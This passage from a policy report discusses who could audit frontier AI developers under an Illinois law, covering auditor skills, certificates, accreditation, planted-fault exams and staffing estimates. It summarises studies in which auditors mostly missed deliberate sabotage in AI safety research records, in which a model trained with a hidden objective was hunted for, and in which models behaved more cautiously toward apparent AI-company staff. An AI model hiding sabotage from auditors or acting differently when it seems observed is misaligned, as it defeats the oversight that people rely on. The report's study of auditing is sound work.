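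The state would also need a list of qualified firms. Illinois has no such list, though California's designations might eventually provide one. Officials should draw the firm by lot from those with the right skills. If officials chose the firm themselves, auditors who wanted more work would have a reason to please the officials instead of the developer. A developer could object to a firm because of a specific conflict, such as work for a competitor, but would otherwise keep its assigned auditor for perhaps three years.

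## Whether there are enough competent auditors, and how to test them

Illinois could draw a developer's auditor by lot only if several competent firms were available, and James and Chase Malackowski doubt that they are. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), they point out that the state requires auditors to be competent but not to hold a licence or certificate, and say that its law describes "a profession that does not exist". The Malackowskis co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from building that profession, but independent research gives them some support. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews publications on auditing AI together with the systems around it. More than half of the publications specified no role for the auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or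 certification. However, most of the audits in the review were proposals, so practice may be somewhat ahead of the literature.

### Why an audit takes a team

An audit team needs at least five kinds of skill to check a developer's claim that its newest model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack by itself.

| Skill | How the team uses it | What the team might miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning evaluation | Repeats the developer's tests with better prompts and tools | An ability that the developer's tests failed to draw out |
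| Security | Judges whether the practice attacks resemble real ones | Tests that are too easy or use outdated software |
| Knowledge of the field | Works out what an attack would do to a hospital or power company | A modest technical result with severe consequences |
| Law | Establishes which duties and promises applied on the release date | A change to the developer's commitments just before release |
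| Audit method | Chooses samples and traces each claim to a record | Missing records, or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence |

Few people have more than two of these skills at the level a frontier audit needs. An experienced evaluator may never have had to defend a sample of company records, and an accountant may not know how easily a model's behaviour changes. For example, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work for AI companies. A good evaluator would repeat important tests under several user identities.

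Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team. This seems too strict for the hiring audit, in which nobody had to understand how the engineers trained the model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) more practically recommends that the team have the skills the system and the problem require, and that the report explain how any missing skills limit the conclusions.

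Even an expert needs time to learn how a particular developer works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether a company's staff still understand research that AI has done for them. The auditors would be as well qualified as the company's own specialists, and would first study its architecture, methods and internal standards. External auditors would have to stay at the company for an extended period. But Chiodo warns that auditors who work alongside the staff and socialise with them will find it harder to criticise them. The paper recommends rotating auditors, which would reduce this problem but require training replacements regularly.

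### Certificates for individuals

The information-technology auditors' association ISACA offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* restricts it to people who hold ISACA's main audit certificate, CISA, or who have a qualification in accounting or internal audit and work in IT audit or advice. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* lists qualifying accountancy bodies, including ones in Nigeria and Hong Kong. Holders must complete ten hours of AI training each year. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American database of occupations, lists no requirement for more than two years' work experience, although the underlying qualifications have their own requirements.

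ISACA's AAIA exam has 90 multiple-choice questions, lasts two and a half hours and costs $459 for members or $599 for others. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 33% covers governance and risk, 46% covers AI operations and 21% covers audit tools and techniques. Methods for testing AI are one of seven topics under operations, so if those topics have equal weight, about six of the 90 questions are about testing.

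ForHumanity, the non-profit that asked NTIA to make auditors liable for false assurance, certifies auditors through several examinations. They must all take its foundation course, which covers the roles in its audit system and the criteria common to every audit. Further courses cover particular rules, such as European data-protection law and New York City's law on hiring tools. ForHumanity was already certifying auditors in 2021, when *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021) described its approach to NIST. The organisation breaks audits into thousands of yes-or-no requirements, which makes it easier for two auditors to reach the same result. This works better for checking whether a company has an ethics committee than for judging whether a model could deceive its developer.

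Neither ISACA nor ForHumanity seems to publish the number of people who hold its certificate.

Other certificates concern ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* requires an examination, five years' work experience (including two with AI management systems), and 300 hours of auditing such systems, or about 38 working days. A candidate who passes the same examination but has no audit experience can instead become an *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor*. PECB evidently doesn't consider the examination alone enough to qualify someone to lead an audit.

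### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024

Accreditors use ISO/IEC 17024 to check whether a body that certifies people does so properly. The standard covers how certifiers handle applications, examine candidates, make decisions, deal with appeals and periodically recheck the people they have certified. Every certificate needs a "scheme" that sets out the competence a job requires and how the certifier will assess it. The standard leaves the scheme's content to its owner, so accreditation can show that a certifier examines candidates fairly and consistently, but the scheme may still require too little competence of a frontier auditor.

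A new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 came out in March 2026. Its main addition is requirements for certifiers that use AI in their own work, for instance to write questions or supervise candidates. ANSI's *How NIST AI Framework Can be Used for ISO/IEC 17024 Compliance* summarises the draft, which would require certifiers to keep people in charge, have experts check the AI's output, show that its use was fair and tell candidates about it. These rules protect the examination but don't add anything about AI to what an auditor must know. Accredited certifiers have until 27 March 2029 to move to the new edition, according to IAS (2026), an American accreditor.

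At least two certificates for AI auditors are accredited under the standard. PECB (2026) announced that UKAS had accredited its lead-auditor scheme on 18 August, under the 2012 edition. ANAB has accredited a similar TRECCERT certificate, which candidates can earn online at a standard price of €699. Both certificates are for auditors of management systems, but PECB's announcement refers to people "implementing and auditing AI systems", which an employer could easily take to include testing a model.

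ISACA's descriptions of the AAIA do not mention accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024. *ANAB Accreditation*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists four of the association's certificates as accredited, but not its certificate in AI governance. An examination can be good without accreditation, but employers then have to rely more on the issuer's own account of it.

### What an examination of knowledge can show

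An exam such as the AAIA can reasonably establish that someone knows the vocabulary, the main risks and the usual ways of gathering evidence, but not that she could audit a frontier model. A multiple-choice question points to the problem, whereas an auditor usually has to find it first. A candidate might correctly answer that leaving 400 rejected women out of a calculation would bias the result, and still not notice they were missing when she compared the company's data with its logs.

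A certifier should be as cautious about people who do well on a written exam as evaluators are about AI models that do well on a computer-security quiz. ISO/IEC 17024 defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills, and it allows practical and observed exams as well as written ones. A certifier could therefore seek accreditation for a much harder test without waiting for a new standard.

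### Auditors and planted faults

One such test is to give auditors work that contains known faults and see what they find. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this with 25 auditors of varying experience. A researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them while trying to reach a wrong conclusion without anyone noticing. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones, containing 33 faults in total.

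The auditors knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged. They received the final report, the code, the results and a log of the researcher's work, along with two reviews by an AI model. They could use other AI tools and rerun the experiments with unlimited computing power, but had only 90 minutes of their own time for each record. Three to six auditors examined each record, for a total of 104 audits.

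The auditors did little better than chance. When the audit of a sabotaged record was paired at random with the audit of an honest one, the auditor of the sabotaged record was the more suspicious 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors fully identified a fault in only 17% of the cases where they could have. A suspicion threshold low enough to catch 82% of sabotaged records would also have flagged 73% of honest ones.

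The experiment was in some ways harder than a real audit, because the saboteur was an expert who knew the honest results beforehand, and the auditors could not interview anyone or spend weeks on the evidence. But they also had the full record and knew that sabotage was common, which made their task easier. Only one person planted the faults, so another saboteur's work might have been easier to detect. Still, an auditor who checks a developer's safety tests has to read much the same kind of record, and her report would be worth little if she did no better than these auditors.

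Access also affects an auditor's results. In an earlier exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. A certifier that compares candidates must therefore give them all the same access.

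The examination must also contain enough planted faults. Suppose a good auditor has an 80% chance of finding each fault and a weak one has a 50% chance. If the examination contains three faults and the pass mark is two, 90% of good auditors will pass, but so will half of the weak ones. With ten faults and a pass mark of seven, 88% of good auditors and only 17% of weak ones will pass. The examination also needs some records without faults, so that a candidate can't pass by objecting to everything.

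Such examinations would take a lot of work, since the certifier needs new cases once candidates start discussing the old ones. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, each project could take up to two weeks, so one researcher might need 20 weeks to prepare ten cases. Cases for simpler audits are much faster to prepare. For example, a certifier can remove a few hundred applicants from a hiring dataset in an afternoon.

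The best AI models may already be better at this task than people. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults without running any experiments, although the difference from the human auditors could be due to chance. An examination should therefore let candidates use the AI tools they would use at work, and test whether they can tell the tools' correct findings from the false ones. Certifiers should also ask which company made the tools, since an auditor who used Claude to audit Anthropic would be relying on the client's own product.

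### Comparison, supervised practice and inspection

Having several auditors examine the same system shows what each one missed. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' records, four out of five auditors fully identified one major fault and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed two other major faults. Across the study, only two of the 33 faults were at least partly identified by every auditor who saw them, and nobody found 16 of them at all. Two auditors who approve the same system may therefore have missed the same fault.

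A second opinion still helps. With half marks for a partial diagnosis, single auditors scored 22% on average. Taking the better of two auditors' answers on each fault raised this to 34%, and taking the best answer from all audits of a record raised it to 47%. The two higher scores require somebody to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. A certifier that planted the faults can do that, but a regulator comparing two real audits may not be able to.

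Supervised practice shows whether trainees have skills that are hard to test in an examination, such as getting a straight answer from a nervous engineer. The supervisor sees how a trainee behaves over weeks, though she may be reluctant to fail a colleague. The main obstacle is the small number of audits. If ten developers each had one audit a year with places for three trainees, and each trainee needed to work on two audits, only 15 people a year could qualify. Trainees could do some of their practice on models that anyone can download, but that would not teach them to investigate a company.

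Of these methods, only the inspection of finished audits covers an auditor's ordinary work, done under commercial pressure and with no examiner watching. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to verify the results, and an oversight body to inspect audits and revoke credentials if necessary. But inspection comes after the developer has relied on the audit, and an inspector who only reads the file will not see evidence that the auditor failed to collect. Inspection also requires competent inspectors. New York City's department overlooked most of the potential problems that the state Comptroller's staff found in the same hiring audits.

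A licensing body could reasonably use tests with planted faults to decide who may start auditing, supervised practice to decide who may lead audits, and inspections to decide who may continue auditing.

### Who is in the market

Firms that audit management systems are entering the market fairly quickly. Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026) reports that Aprio, an American accounting firm with annual revenue of $681 million, received ANAB's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in April. It joined BSI, Schellman and other certifiers.

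Frontier audits are harder to staff. The Malackowskis think that large accounting firms can hire technical specialists but will struggle to fit the specialists' work into accounting standards. Evaluation labs such as METR have the technical skill, but they mostly test models and don't audit compliance. The Malackowskis also say that many of these labs have research relationships with developers. The Illinois law forbids financial interests, and a research partnership without one may well be legal, so the Malackowskis' claim that the law forbids these relationships is too broad.

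A partnership could combine the two groups' strengths. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large professional firm could hire specialist evaluators as subcontractors or form a consortium with them. They also list law firms and security testers among possible providers. Illinois seems to allow such partnerships, since its competence test includes experience contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety.

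The Malackowskis are optimistic about the supply of auditors in the long run. They argue that professions have usually formed after somebody found a way to measure a new risk. For example, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. They also credit the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building a profession around company audits. But New York had licensed accountants since 1896, so Congress could call on existing professionals. Illinois has far fewer AI auditors to call on, and its first audits are due in 2028.

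### How many people Illinois would need

Nobody seems to have published how many people a frontier audit requires. The rough estimate below assumes that the Illinois audit duty applies to ten developers and that each audit team member spends 36 weeks a year on audits and the rest on training, research and holidays. The team sizes and durations are also assumptions, chosen to fit the two lowest assurance levels.

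| | AAL-1 audit | AAL-2 audit |
|---|---|---|
| People on each team | 12 | 20 |
| Weeks of work per person | 12 | 30 |
| Person-weeks per developer | 144 | 600 |
| Person-weeks for ten developers | 1,440 | 6,000 |
| Full-time staff needed | 40 | About 167 |

Rechecking one audit in five at full length would raise the totals to 48 and 200. The higher total is close to Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of public auditing staff.

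Forty people would be enough if the audits were spread evenly over the year, but they may not be. If all ten developers wanted an AAL-1 audit in the same 12 weeks, they would need 120 people at once. If a third of each team were machine-learning evaluators, 40 evaluators would be needed, and METR already has six people working inside Anthropic alone. Pay is another difficulty. At $600,000 per audit, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for AAL-1, the firm would have about $4,200 for each person-week, or $150,000 a year for each member of staff over 36 weeks of audits, before any overheads. Frontier developers can offer good evaluators much more, so audits may cost more than the estimate or use smaller teams.

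Auditors of management systems should be easier to find. If 5,000 companies each needed ten auditor-days a year, and each auditor worked 150 such days, about 330 auditors would be enough. ISACA says it draws on 460,000 professionals in security, governance, assurance and related fields. Retraining 1% of them would provide 4,600 auditors. The shortage is therefore mainly of people who can test frontier models and prefer auditing developers to working for them.

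### Strict and loose entry rules

Strict entry rules keep out weak auditors, but they can leave developers with little choice. Suppose only four firms pass a demanding test. If two of them sell consulting to a developer and a third has reached the limit on consecutive audits, only one firm is left in the state's random draw. That firm could charge what it liked, and the state would be reluctant to suspend it for poor work.

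Rules on independence can have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Under a 15% limit, a firm that audited only frontier developers and charged them equal fees would need at least seven clients. If there were ten developers with one auditor each, only one such firm could meet the limit. The limit would barely affect a large accounting firm with thousands of other clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that specialists could also audit other companies.

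Looser rules bring in more firms, but certifiers may then compete by asking less of candidates. Exemplar Global, which certifies auditors in many fields, has stopped requiring evidence of audit experience for most of its certificates, for both new applicants and renewals. It may have had good reasons, and the change doesn't prove that its auditors became worse, but it shows that a certifier can drop a requirement clients might think essential. Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials to prevent a race to the bottom.

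A certifier that is short of auditors can also help more people reach the existing standard. APSCA, an association for auditors who inspect working conditions, has too few certified auditors in some regions. Its *Understanding the Exam Journey* describes a pilot programme that offers candidates in India webinars and other help with the exam. A certifier of AI auditors could offer candidates practice cases, and governments could pay for the computing power that small firms need to work through them.

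Licensing bodies can also make better use of people who don't qualify to lead an audit. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let someone who recently left a developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, with the conflict disclosed. A new firm could test models under an experienced lead auditor until it had shown that it could find planted faults by itself. Brundage and colleagues advise policymakers to monitor the number of qualified auditors, and to consider paying for training or encouraging new firms if too few auditors carry out most audits.
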